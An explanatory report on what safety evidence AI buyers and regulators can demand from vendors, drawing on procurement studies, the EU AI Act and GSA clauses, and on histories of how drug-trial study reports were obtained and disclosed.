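# What safety evidence buyers and regulators can realistically demand from AI vendors

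## Who holds safety evidence about an AI product, and who asks for it

Safety evidence about an AI product is information that lets an outsider judge how the product fails, how often, and what harm results. It includes training records, pre-release test results, reports of faults in use, and descriptions of safeguards. The developer, the company that trained the underlying model, holds most of it. A buyer deals with the vendor, the company that sells the product. The vendor may be the developer, a reseller, or an integrator (a firm that builds other companies' models into its own products).

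*Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026), which the British technology trade association techUK wrote after a workshop with vendors, buyers and lawyers, notes that most organisations encounter AI as buyers and describes buyers who get little beyond marketing. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 forms that vendors had filled in for US local governments. The form asks how well the system performs, but 21 of the 39 contained no results, and one described a system able to "revolutionize government operations".

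### Where knowledge drops out along the supply chain

An AI supply chain is the set of organisations whose work ends up in one product. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) treats it as a network, in which "upstream" means closer to the origin and "downstream" closer to the end. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) sorts the chain's members into six roles, from infrastructure firms to consumers. The example here is simplified to a straight line. Suppose a city wants a chatbot to answer questions about building permits. A developer trains the model, a cloud host runs it, an integrator adds the city's documents and some filters, a reseller holds the government contract, and the city pays. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) uses a similar chatbot to illustrate that each company can generally see only the part it manages.

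The developer knows what went into the training data, which tests the model failed, and which attacks got past its safeguards. It publishes some of this in a system card, its own account of the model's training, tests and risks. Anyone who buys the model or builds on it doesn't see what the developer leaves out.

The developer, in turn, may not see how its model is used through a cloud host. AWS's *Data retention*, the documentation for Amazon's service for running other companies' models, states that AWS does not currently share customers' prompts and outputs with the models' developers. Some developers require human review of use as a condition of access, as Anthropic does for its Claude Fable 5 models, but even then AWS staff do the reviewing, and the material stays with AWS for up to 30 days. This protects the city's data, but if the chatbot gives a resident dangerous advice, the developer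 does not learn of it unless somebody reports it. Hosting can also change how a model behaves. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers. The Decoder reported that the symptoms differed by platform and model and that Anthropic's internal checks did not catch them right away.

The integrator knows its own filters and instructions but often knows little about the underlying model. Vendors who build on models such as GPT-4 told Kuehnert and colleagues that they were unable, rather than unwilling, to answer questions about training data, licences or model internals. Trade groups said much the same in 2026 to the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, when it was drafting a contract clause for language models. According to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on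 Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), developers typically do not tell downstream customers whether they have configured a model to comply with foreign law. The Business Software Alliance (2026) said that documentation often omits which earlier models a model was adapted from. Both groups were arguing for lighter duties, so they had reason to stress how little their members could find out. The alliance's members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere, which develop models themselves and could supply some of the missing facts.

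A reseller may have only the contract and whatever documents the developer sends. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a US budget office memorandum with purchasing rules on political neutrality in language models, Vought (2025) warned federal agencies that sources closer to the developer generally have more information. He wrote that when an agency buys through an intermediary, what it can learn depends on whether the developer is willing to cooperate through that intermediary.

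Buyers miss some safety evidence because they don't ask for it. Participants in the techUK workshop reported that buyers rarely ask for model cards (short system cards), largely because most procurement staff cannot yet interpret them. They also reported that vendors switch on AI features in products already under contract, sometimes without the buyer's knowledge. Buyers who don't know about a feature can't ask for evidence about it.

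Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act calls for written agreements to close information gaps between upstream and downstream companies. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a study of hiring tools, concludes that significant gaps remain for companies that build on someone else's model, and notes that the authorities are entitled to see more information than those companies are.

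### What vendors call secret, and why

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes steps to keep secret. American and European law both use tests of this kind, and a vendor labelling a document a trade secret does not make it one. Commercially confidential information is a wider category that covers any business information an authority may withhold because its release would harm the company's competitive position, such as the terms of a supply contract or a plan to enter a new market.

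Vendors withhold safety evidence for three reasons, and each calls for a different answer.

Some vendors hesitate to share safety evidence because competitors could copy it. One vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues that it would leave its methods off a public form because "that's our edge". Another expected competitors to obtain anything it wrote to a government agency through public-records requests. This worry is reasonable for training methods, prompts and design choices, but much less so for a failure rate, which is of little use to a competitor trying to build the product.

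Attackers could misuse safety evidence. For example, a list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards is useful both for repairing the model and for attacking it. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* explains that the same concern leads developers to restrict access to models whose abilities have both civil and harmful uses. This concern can justify sharing evidence with only a few trusted readers, even when the evidence has no commercial value.

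Evidence could also embarrass the vendor or get it sued. Vendors interviewed about FactSheets, the local-government forms, mentioned legal risk as well as competition, and earlier interview studies cited by Kuehnert and colleagues found fear of reputational harm. Here the vendor's interest conflicts directly with the buyer's, because a result that would embarrass the vendor is usually the one the buyer most needs.

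A single test report can raise all three concerns, because it may describe the testing method, list the successful attacks and record a poor score. A vendor that calls the whole report a trade secret protects the score along with the method. Redaction, which means removing passages before sharing a document, can withhold the method while disclosing the score, but the vendor usually chooses what to remove. A buyer can at least ask which of the three harms each removed passage would cause if disclosed.

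### Five kinds of evidence, from cheap to costly

The table sets out what a buyer or authority might ask for, roughly in order of what it costs the vendor to agree.

| Evidence | What the vendor gives up | Who learns the contents |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own documents | Staff time; the vendor picks the contents | The buyer, often the public |
| Tests that the buyer runs | Control over the questions | The buyer |
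| Inspection by an outsider | A view of internal systems, records or staff | The inspector; others get a report |
| Confidential filing with an authority | Unflattering facts, to a body that can act on them | The authority |
| Public release | Control over who reads it, permanently | Everyone, competitors and attackers included |

The order is only approximate in the middle, since an inspector who spends months inside a company may see more than any filing contains. Evidence that costs the vendor more isn't necessarily more useful to the buyer. A confidential filing can be expensive and revealing, yet the buyer may learn nothing because they can't read it. An afternoon of tests on the city's own permit questions costs the vendor almost nothing and may settle whether the chatbot is fit to use.

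Three arrangements fall between keeping documents private and publishing them in full. Structured access lets outsiders use or examine a system under set technical and legal limits, without giving them a copy. How much access is enough depends on the question. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* found through interviews that researchers' needs varied greatly between fields. Confidential disclosure means giving information to a regulator, buyer or assessor who has a duty not to publish it. In a third-party audit, a body independent of both vendor and buyer examines the vendor's claims or practices against stated criteria.

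In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for combining the three at the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They accept that many safety details are legitimately confidential, and propose that auditors see them under secure conditions and publish only conclusions. They observe that most outside assessments today rely on public information and public products. Their best argument is that companies already open sensitive records, on controlled terms, to financial auditors, possible acquirers, product-testing laboratories and the specialists they hire to break into their computer systems. Information disclosed this way remains a trade secret because the recipient has a duty to keep it confidential. The need for secrecy is therefore a good reason to refuse to publish safety evidence, but a poor reason to refuse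 to let an auditor inspect it.

### What can make a vendor agree

Buyers have leverage because they can refuse to buy, and they have more of it when they act together. The GovAI Coalition, an alliance of more than 600 US public bodies, wrote the form that Kuehnert and colleagues studied, and vendors must complete it to join. A small buyer acting alone has less leverage, and participants in the techUK workshop thought buyers generally lacked either the leverage or the technical knowledge to demand more than vendors offered.

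After signing, a buyer can refuse to pay if the contract ties payment to the evidence. Vought directed US agencies to mark relevant transparency requirements as material to eligibility and payment, which helps justify ending the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. Those requirements concern political bias, but an agency could treat safety test requirements the same way.

Both threats fall on the company that signed the contract, which may not hold the evidence. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked GSA to excuse contractors wherever a developer refuses to disclose proprietary information. That exemption would be fair to the contractor, but it would leave only the agency to bear the consequences of the developer's refusal. GSA pushes duties down the supply chain. Its June 2026 draft defined four supply-chain roles, each with its own companion clause,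 according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. The final text dropped those definitions, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a law firm's summary from October 2026. Contractors must instead pass the clause on to subcontractors who design, develop, deploy or operate the AI, and must document their checks on those subcontractors. The new definition of a subcontractor covers firms that process, transmit or handle government data, so it may not cover a developer whose model runs on a cloud host and who never receives the data.

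Authorities have a stronger threat, which is to keep a product off the market. In the European Union, the AI Office has had powers over developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *Model access is a supply chain* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Unless, lists these powers as demanding documents, running evaluations and restricting a model's availability on the market. The office began gently, by sending letters to ask, among other things, what access developers give outside evaluators.

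Litigation can force disclosure of records that no contract covers, but it is slow and usually comes after the harm. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) describe how a company can demand that the person suing prove access is necessary, while withholding the material that contains the proof. Courts declined to order disclosure of source code in 21 of 24 disputes over TrueAllele, a DNA-analysis program that prosecutors use in criminal trials. Evidence about a purchased system is even harder to get, because its developer is not a party to the case and has more protection from compelled access. By the time a court rules, the developer may have updated or retired the model. Still, when courts did compel disclosure and clear flaws emerged, the cases often settled, which suggests that the withheld evidence mattered.

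### Why medicines, and where the comparison is weak

Medicine has the longest record of this kind of dispute. Drug companies run many of the trials on their own products, and doctors and health services cannot repeat them. For decades, companies and some regulators treated the full trial reports as commercially confidential. Researchers spent years obtaining them, and drug regulators later adopted disclosure policies. This history shows what outsiders found once they had the documents, and how far companies complied when rules required release.

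The comparison with drugs is weak in two places. A drug stays essentially the same after approval, so a ten-year-old trial report still describes the tablet on sale, but vendors keep updating AI products. Between March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code, its programming tool, that lowered the quality of its work. One reduced the default amount of reasoning, one contained a bug that made the model discard its earlier reasoning, and one capped the length of its messages between steps (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*). Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong, and published the causes only after weeks of complaints. Developers who reached the model directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected, so a buyer who tested it that way would have missed the decline. Brundage and colleagues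 warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

The other weakness is that most AI products need no approval before sale, with exceptions such as software sold as a medical device. A drug company must give a regulator an extensive file before it can sell a drug, and the regulator keeps that file in an archive, where researchers can request it. No authority holds such a file for most AI products, so the buyer has to negotiate a contract that requires the vendor to create one, and do so before signing, while the vendor still wants the sale.

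## Case histories: how drug trial reports were obtained and what they showed

A company that wants to sell a new medicine sends the regulator a clinical study report on each trial. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* (Wieseler, McGauran and colleagues, 2012) lists what the report contains: the protocol (the plan of the trial), the plan for the statistics, results on all outcomes, and listings of individual patients' data. A report can run to thousands of pages, but most doctors see only a journal article of perhaps ten. Until 2010, few people outside the companies and the regulators could compare the two.

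### Diet drugs: an official reads the file

In June 2007 Gøtzsche and Jørgensen, researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Denmark, asked the European Medicines Agency for the study reports and protocols on two weight-loss drugs, Roche's orlistat and Sanofi-Aventis's rimonabant. The agency assesses medicines for sale throughout the EU. The researchers wanted to do their own analysis of the trials because earlier studies suggested that biased reporting was common. The agency refused twice, saying that release would harm the companies' commercial interests.

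In October 2007 the researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU bodies. He can criticise and recommend, but can't order anyone to release a document. His final decision sets out three years of argument, much of which would be familiar to anyone who has asked an AI vendor for test results.

The agency argued that competitors could use the reports to start developing the same drug or a similar one, and to work out the company's long-term plans. The researchers found this hard to believe. The reports covered trials on patients, which are the last stage of development, and companies were happy to publish the earlier laboratory work because it attracted investors. Unpublished results also tended to be worse than published ones, so a competitor who read them would be less keen to copy the drug.

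The agency also cited the workload. It said the file on one of the drugs came to about 500 volumes of 300 to 400 pages each, and its staff would have to remove personal data from all of them. It added that the redacted documents would be worthless to the researchers.

It also put the burden of proof on the people requesting the documents, who had not shown that disclosure would save lives. They admitted they couldn't show this, because the evidence was in those documents.

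The Ombudsman proposed a settlement in January 2009, but the agency rejected it. That August the researchers told him, for comparison, that the Danish Medicines Agency had agreed within a year of their request to release reports on another slimming drug. The drug's maker objected, but the Danish health ministry backed the release, and the researchers received 56 study reports totalling 14,309 pages. Danish staff had blacked out patient numbers and descriptions of individual side effects but missed one page, where the researchers found nothing that could identify a patient.

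On 6 October 2009 the Ombudsman's staff inspected the European agency's file. By then the researchers had narrowed their request to 15 late-stage trials. The reports on the seven orlistat trials filled 33 volumes, at roughly 1,500 to 2,000 pages per trial. Those on the eight rimonabant trials were longer, at an estimated 4,000 to 26,000 pages each, but the agency already had them as PDF files. The inspectors found nothing about the drugs' composition, how the companies made them, or how they planned to market them. Patients were identified only by number. The names of the doctors who ran the trials were separate from the rest of the text, so staff could remove them quickly.

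The Ombudsman then checked the reports against each part of the agency's own definition of commercially confidential information. The reports contained no unpatented research, no formulae or manufacturing secrets, and no business plans. EU case law also required the agency to show that release would "specifically and actually" undermine a commercial interest and that the risk was reasonably foreseeable rather than hypothetical, which it had not done.

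In May 2010 he concluded that the refusal was maladministration. PharmaTimes' *EU drugs agency slammed again over data access* noted that this was his second decision against the agency on access to data in two months. The agency agreed to release the data at the end of August. The researchers received it in February 2011, three years and eight months after asking. While they waited, rimonabant left the market because the agency recommended suspending its sale in 2008.

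The agency maintained its description of the documents for two years, then dropped it within a year of the Ombudsman reading them. The Ombudsman could not compel release, but he had the right to read the documents and no stake in what he found. A buyer who suspects that a vendor's secrecy claim is too broad could ask for a similar but much quicker review, in which a neutral reader bound to confidentiality checks only whether the withheld pages contain what the vendor says they do.

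### From release on request to routine publication

The European Medicines Agency adopted a new access policy on 30 November 2010. Anyone could now request the documents in a medicine's file, including study reports, once the agency had decided on the medicine. In *Ombudsman applauds European Medicines Agency's adoption of new transparency policy* (2010), the Ombudsman linked the change to his recommendations in the slimming-drug case and in another about suspected adverse reactions to an acne drug. By 2014 the agency had released more than 1.9 million pages, though two companies had gone to court to stop it.

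Some people worried that outsiders would keep running analyses until they found a harm that had arisen by chance, and so damage confidence in good drugs. Slattery, who worked at the agency, replied in *Sharing clinical trial data on patient level* (2014), written with Koenig and others, that regulators already dealt with many false alarms. From 2009 to 2012 the agency's safety group reviewed 7,557 possible problems with medicines and found 185 of them genuine, about one in 40. Trials should also produce fewer false alarms of some kinds, because they have a comparison group, which most other sources of safety data lack. He added that any company harmed by a release knows it and can go to court, while the patients who benefit never find out.

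Researchers who requested documents still had to find out which ones existed and then wait for them. By 2012 senior regulators wanted to go further. In *Open Clinical Trial Data for All?* (2012), Eichler, Abadie and colleagues wrote for the agency and three national authorities that it was "neither desirable nor realistic" to keep trial data as hard to obtain as it was. In October 2014 the agency adopted Policy 0070, under which it publishes study reports on a website without waiting for a request. The policy applied to new applications from January 2015, and the first reports went online in October 2016.

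The policy covers the company's overview and summaries of its clinical evidence, the study reports themselves, and three appendices: the protocol with its amendments, a blank copy of the form on which doctors recorded each patient's data, and the statistical methods. The agency publishes these documents whether it approved the medicine, refused it, or the company withdrew the application. Companies have little reason to write up the failures themselves. Anyone can register and read the reports on screen, and people who give proof of identity can download them for non-commercial research. Users must promise not to use the reports to get a medicine approved elsewhere.

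The European Medicines Agency's publication policy does not cover medicines that companies license country by country, and older files remain available only on request. *Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU* (Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk, 2023) reports that the agency planned a second phase for individual patient data but had not carried it out by 2023. After a long suspension, the agency resumed publication with medicines it assessed from September 2023. Since May 2025, the policy has covered all new applications, extensions of product lines and new uses of existing medicines, but not generics or biosimilars (close copies of biological drugs), according to the agency's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP)* (2025).

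#### How a company must justify a redaction

In the policy itself, the European Medicines Agency (2019) starts from the position that clinical data are in general not commercially confidential. It accepts exceptions, such as details of a company's own laboratory tests or of studies it is planning. A company can't simply point to that list, however. It must fill in a table with a separate reason for every passage it wants to black out. Henry-Eude (2015), in *Guidance to pharmaceutical industry on redacting commercially confidential information (CCI)*, told companies that each reason must:

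- identify the information exactly
- show what is innovative about it, given what is already public in that field
- name the current development programme it belongs to
- explain how release would harm the company's economic interest or competitive position.

The agency rejects a redaction if the information is already public, is common knowledge among specialists, or is necessary to understand the report. It also rejects reasons that are too vague or irrelevant. Henry-Eude's examples of bad reasons include the time and money a company spent on a method, the absence of the results from any journal, and the fear that readers might take safety information out of context.

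The European Medicines Agency's detailed guidance lists information that the agency never treats as confidential. The list includes adverse reactions, even those that the approved product information leaves out, as well as the protocol, the statistical methods, the main outcomes and the results of inspections during the trial. The agency's *Summary of changes to the ‘External guidance’* (2025) records only small changes to this chapter of the guidance (new links and a shorter table).

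If a company still disagrees, it can go to court. When it asks for an interim order, the agency publishes the report with the disputed passages blacked out until the court rules. The agency doesn't publish the companies' reasons or its own verdicts on them, so a reader who sees a passage blacked out as confidential can't tell how good the argument for it was. In the first year, confidentiality redactions amounted to only 0.01% of the pages published.

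Competitors do read the published reports. Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk cite 2013 research that found drug companies, lawyers and consultants had made most of the early requests under the 2010 policy. In a later survey by the agency, industry users of the website said they compared themselves with other companies and tracked rivals' activities. The companies' worry therefore had some basis, but it didn't justify withholding whole reports, because data exclusivity rules stop rivals, for a period of years, from using even published data to get their own products approved. AI vendors have no equivalent protection for published test results, so they may reasonably ask for tighter terms of use than drug companies get.

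### Tamiflu: stockpiles first, trial reports later

Oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, is an antiviral drug for influenza. Governments bought it in bulk to prepare for a pandemic. The United States spent more than a billion dollars on its stockpile, according to Wieseler and colleagues, and the British National Audit Office put the United Kingdom's spending on Tamiflu at £424 million.

The stronger argument for spending such sums was that the drug prevented serious complications and kept people out of hospital. Shortening an ordinary bout of flu would hardly have justified them. The argument about complications and hospital stays drew on a 2003 analysis that pooled ten Roche trials, eight of which had never appeared in a journal. Reviewers at Cochrane, the international network that collects and assesses medical evidence, had also relied on this analysis. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician,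 Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that they had accepted its conclusions without seeing most of the trials.

In September 2009 the reviewers, among them Tom Jefferson and Peter Doshi, asked Roche for the data. Roche first wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement, and they did not. It then sent material with too little detail to check the methods or results of the unpublished trials. After more requests, it had supplied about 3,200 pages by 2010, containing parts of study reports but lacking much of the detail the reviewers needed.

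The reviewers asked the European Medicines Agency for study reports on 25 January 2011, eight weeks after it had adopted the new access policy. *Open data 5 years on* (Doshi and Jefferson, 2016) gives the dates. The agency agreed within two weeks, sent the first documents after nine weeks and sent the last after 17. The reviewers had asked for 31 study reports and received 16, a total of 25,453 pages in four batches, with nothing blacked out. They didn't have to explain why they wanted the reports. Gøtzsche and Jørgensen had waited more than ten times as long for the same kind of document from the agency.

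The reports let the reviewers work out how many of Roche's trials might belong in their review. The reports also described serious adverse events that the journal articles had not mentioned. The reviewers stopped relying on journal articles for this drug and used the regulatory documents instead. But the agency did not have everything, and Roche kept the rest until 2013, when it handed over the full reports. By then the *British Medical Journal* had been publishing the correspondence between Roche and the reviewers as part of a campaign for open data.

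The results came out in April 2014, four and a half years after the first request. Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children*, combined 20 trials:

| Outcome | Effect of oseltamivir compared with placebo |
|---|---|
| Time until symptoms first eased, adults | 16.8 hours shorter (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 25.1), out of about seven days |
| Admission to hospital, adults | No significant difference |
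| Pneumonia as recorded by trial doctors, adults | 1 percentage point lower |
| Nausea, adults | 3.7 percentage points higher |
| Vomiting, adults | 4.6 percentage points higher |
| Flu with symptoms, in people taking the drug as prevention | 55% lower |

The study reports revealed weaknesses in the pneumonia result that a reader could not have seen from the pooled figure alone. That figure implies that treating 100 adults prevents one case, which appears to support the stockpiles. The reports include the forms that doctors filled in during the trials, which showed the reviewers how each trial had defined pneumonia. None of the reports described confirmation by laboratory or other diagnostic tests. In the five trials that used a more detailed form to record the diagnosis, the benefit was no longer statistically significant.

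*Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults* (Dobson, Whitley and colleagues, 2015) reached a more favourable conclusion. It used individual patient data from Roche's trials, and Roche funded the work through a foundation. It found that, in patients with confirmed influenza, complications requiring antibiotics fell from 8.7% to 4.9% with treatment, and hospital admissions from 1.7% to 0.6%.

The two teams disagreed mainly about whom to count. Jefferson's team counted everyone who entered a trial, whether or not tests later confirmed influenza, partly because they suspected that the drug affected the antibody test used to confirm it. Dobson's team thought it fairer to judge an influenza drug only on people who had influenza. Disclosure did not end the dispute, but it let other specialists see why the teams disagreed and check each side's figures, which nobody outside Roche and the regulators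 could do when governments placed their orders.

### Reboxetine: a payer treats missing data as no proof

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) assesses treatments for the country's statutory health insurance. It routinely asks drug companies for a list of all their trials on a drug, published or not, and then for the full study reports. At the time it could only ask, and in 16 assessments finished between 2006 and early 2011 it obtained study reports for 101 of 268 trials. The manufacturer of Exubera, an inhaled insulin, refused outright. When IQWiG asked the European Medicines Agency for the reports in March 2007, it learned that the agency would not release them without the manufacturer's consent.

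Pfizer's antidepressant reboxetine had been on the European market since 1997. IQWiG knew of at least 16 trials of the drug with about 4,600 patients, but Pfizer had given it usable data on only about 1,600 of them. In a draft report in June 2009, IQWiG said it could find no proof that the drug helped, because the missing trials might well reverse the apparent results of the available ones. It told the press that Pfizer was concealing data. After an intense public debate, Pfizer sent the study reports in time for the final assessment that November.

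The next year, IQWiG's researchers published *Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression* (Eyding, Lelgemann and colleagues, 2010), which combined 13 trials with 4,098 patients. Data on 74% of those patients had never been published.

The odds of remission (being largely free of symptoms) were 1.17 times as high with reboxetine as with placebo. The 95% confidence interval was 0.91 to 1.51, so the trials were compatible with no benefit. Reboxetine did worse than SSRIs, the most widely used type of antidepressant, with odds of remission 0.80 times as high (0.67 to 0.96). Patients on reboxetine had about twice the odds of dropping out because of side effects as patients on placebo. The published trials alone had overstated the benefit by up to 115% against placebo and up to 23% against other antidepressants, and had understated the harm.

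The German health insurance system stopped paying for reboxetine in 2011, but European medicines regulators reviewed the drug that year and concluded that its benefits still outweighed its risks, with the clearest effect in severe depression. The two could reasonably reach different answers from the same trials, because a payer decides whether a drug is worth buying when others exist, while a regulator decides whether it should be on sale at all.

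IQWiG, which had no power to inspect anything or to fine Pfizer, decided how it would treat missing evidence and announced this before its final verdict. A German law that took effect in 2011 applied the same approach to new medicines generally. The manufacturer must submit a dossier with its study reports, and if the evidence is incomplete, the authorities treat any added benefit over existing treatments as unproven.

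Buyers of AI systems can apply this rule without new legislation by stating in a tender that they will score a missing test result as a failed one. The rule worked in Germany partly because the health insurance system covers most of the population, so Pfizer could not ignore the loss. A small buyer applying it alone might just receive fewer bids.

### What a summary leaves out

Researchers may have fought for these reports because they already doubted the drugs, so most publications may be more reliable than these cases suggest. Several studies compared publications with regulatory documents across many trials.

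A company must give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its protocol before it starts a trial that it will use to seek approval. The FDA therefore knows which trials took place, including those that went badly, and which result each was meant to test. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues used FDA reviews to identify 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and then looked for the matching journal articles.

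The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and companies or their researchers published 37 of these. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of those, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that Turner's team thought conveyed a positive result, and three were published as negative. In the published articles, 94% of the trials appeared positive, compared with 51% of all the trials in the FDA's judgment. The average effect of the drugs looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data, and the difference ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

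Most of the drugs still beat placebo in the full data. But without that data, a doctor could not tell how large the benefit was, and so could not weigh it against side effects and price.

The FDA's reviews are much shorter than study reports, so finding missing trials doesn't require thousands of pages. A complete list of trials and their main results would be enough. *Reporting of harms outcomes*, which compares journal articles on orlistat with the drug's study reports, distinguishes missing trials from published trials whose articles give a misleading account of what happened. Readers need more detail to detect a misleading account.

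IQWiG measured how much more. Its researchers took the 268 trials from the 16 assessments and checked each available document for 12 items that a reader needs in order to judge a trial. These included how the researchers assigned patients to treatments, what the main outcome was, and what adverse events occurred. Wieseler and colleagues summarise the findings:

| Type of document | Trials for which IQWiG had one | Items with complete information |
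|---|---|---|
| Journal article | 192 (72%) | 46% |
| Report in a public trial registry | 78 (29%) | 51% |
| Clinical study report | 101 (38%) | 90% |

*Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes* (Wieseler, Wolfram and colleagues, 2013), a follow-up from the same institute, looked at the reporting of results instead of methods. It covered the outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths, symptoms, quality of life and side effects, in the 101 trials with full study reports. The study reports gave complete information on 86% of these outcomes, compared with 39% for articles and registry entries combined. For quality of life, the study reports were complete on only 57% of outcomes.

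IQWiG had only the study reports that companies chose to provide, so these figures may not hold for the reports they withheld. Its staff also declared that they supported public access to full reports because they needed them for their work. The gap is too wide for either point to explain.

The orlistat reports that Gøtzsche and Jørgensen had fought for eventually showed that study reports can also omit information. *Assessment of Adverse Events in Protocols, Clinical Study Reports, and Published Papers* (Schroll, Penninga and Gøtzsche, 2016) examined 8,716 pages on seven trials with 4,225 participants. The journal articles reported between 3% and 33% of the adverse events that doctors had recorded during the trials. Most of the articles stated that all adverse events had been recorded but left some out using filters applied after the fact, for instance by listing only the more frequent events.

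For one trial, the researchers also counted adverse events by hand from an appendix that listed them patient by patient. They found 1,318 events that the main text of the study report had not counted. Roche had counted a complaint once even if the patient had it several times, and the report did not explain this. Patients on orlistat spent an average of 22.7 days with adverse events, compared with 14.9 days for patients on placebo. Neither the study report nor the article gave that comparison.

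Policy 0070 would not have revealed this, because the three appendices it covers do not include patient-by-patient listings of adverse events. A researcher who wanted to repeat the count on a newer drug would have to request those listings separately.

An AI vendor's summary can mislead in each of these ways. Suppose a vendor tells a city that its permit chatbot gave a wrong answer in 2% of tests. The vendor may have run five sets of tests and reported the best, as happened with the antidepressants. It may have used a loose definition of a wrong answer, as the Tamiflu trials did with pneumonia, or counted a mistake once however often the chatbot repeated it, as Roche did with side effects. The city can easily address the first problem by asking for a signed list of every test the vendor ran on that version. It needs the scoring instructions, usually a few pages long, to check for the second.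 It needs individual questions and answers only for the third, and a random sample of a few hundred would probably be enough.

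## Compliance records: where drug data disclosure fell short

By 2015 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) was releasing trial documents on request and had promised to publish new ones routinely. US law required sponsors (the companies, universities and others who run trials) to post their results. Researchers have measured how far all three arrangements fell short, and trade secrets explain only part of the shortfall.

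### Requests to the European agency slowed down

Doshi and Jefferson, two of the reviewers who investigated Tamiflu, got their first 16 study reports from the EMA in 17 weeks. By May 2015 they had made 12 requests for trial data and related documents, and they logged how long each one took.

The agency took between one and 13 weeks to give its first answer. It refused four requests, for reasons that included ongoing court cases, but reversed three of those refusals when the researchers appealed. One appeal took 33 weeks. By June 2015 the agency had completed nine requests, in a median time of 43 weeks. A request about two vaccines from the 2009 influenza pandemic took 186 weeks, more than three and a half years.

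The agency also began sending documents in smaller pieces:

| Request | Pages received | Batches | Average pages per batch | Time to last batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2011: oseltamivir (Tamiflu) | 25,453 | 4 | 6,363 | 17 weeks |
| April 2014: adalimumab, an anti-inflammatory drug | 20,793 | 12 | 1,733 | 49 weeks |
| May 2014: two vaccines and an antiviral | 6,355 | 22 | 289 | Unfinished after 47 weeks |

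The researchers found it hard to keep up with the small batches. They sometimes had to reassemble a single study report from several parts, and they had only 15 working days to appeal against the redactions in each batch.

Rising demand explains part of the slowdown. The agency received about 20 requests a month in the first two years of its access policy and nearly twice as many in the following six months. Over the same period, the number of pages it released fell from about 70,000 a month to 44,000. In *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070*, Ferran and Nevitt (2019) calculated from the agency's figures that companies and their advisers made 76% of requests.

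Until September 2013, five people at the agency handled requests alongside other work. The agency then replaced them with a full-time team of 12, yet the adalimumab request, seven months later, took nearly three times as long as the first request and produced fewer pages. The agency also had no public list of the documents it held, and ten of the 12 requests needed further correspondence, for example to find out which documents could be requested.

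One team's experience can't establish a typical waiting time, and Doshi and Jefferson judged eight of their 12 requests fully successful. Still, they had more practice at requesting data than almost anyone, and their waits were longer in 2014 than in 2011.

### Nearly five years without routine publication

Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk report that the EMA published study reports on 50 medicines in the first year of routine publication. The agency suspended publication in December 2018 to keep more urgent work going, because Britain's departure from the EU forced it to move from London to Amsterdam.

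EMA resumed publication in 2020 for Covid-19 medicines only, and in September 2023 for medicines with new active substances, according to *Legacy procedures*, a presentation for the agency (Fernández López, 2024). The first reports on the latter medicines became available in January 2024 (EMA, *Clinical data publication*). The wider scope adopted in 2025 still excludes generics and biosimilars, whose files usually contain little trial data and attracted few readers (LexBlog).

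The agency still published on a large scale during the suspension. In 2022 it released 206,771 pages on Covid-19 medicines, and users downloaded documents 57,428 times, according to EMA (2023). It had the means to publish reports on the medicines that attracted the most public attention, but not on the rest. In November 2024 it was still presenting proposals for the older files.

An EU regulation gives people a right to request the agency's documents, but only the agency's own policy required routine publication. Its managers could therefore suspend publication when they were short of staff. An AI vendor that has publicly promised to publish test results can stop at least as easily, so a buyer who depends on those results needs the promise in the contract.

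### Privacy redactions remove details of harm

Companies blacked out very little of the published reports as commercially confidential. They removed much more to protect patients' privacy, including some information that matters a great deal for judging safety.

A study report usually includes narratives, which are short accounts of individual patients who had serious problems. They describe, in order, when the patient took the drug, what went wrong and what the doctor did. The EMA's guidance tells companies to anonymise narratives rather than remove them. But a November 2017 check, which Ferran and Nevitt cite, found that companies had blacked out the narratives completely in most of the reports published by then.

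Tables of side effects from drug trials can omit or alter what was originally reported, and a researcher who has only the tables can't tell. Before counting side effects, companies translate each doctor's description into a standard term. In four trials of the antidepressant duloxetine for urinary incontinence, one patient's "nervous breakdown" became "mental disorder", and another's report of "feeling drugged" was recorded in the tables as sleepiness. Five patients, all taking duloxetine, had a total of eight adverse events that appeared only in the narratives, which are written accounts of individual patients. In nine other trials, of duloxetine for depression, the narratives and the tables suggested different numbers of events related to suicide.

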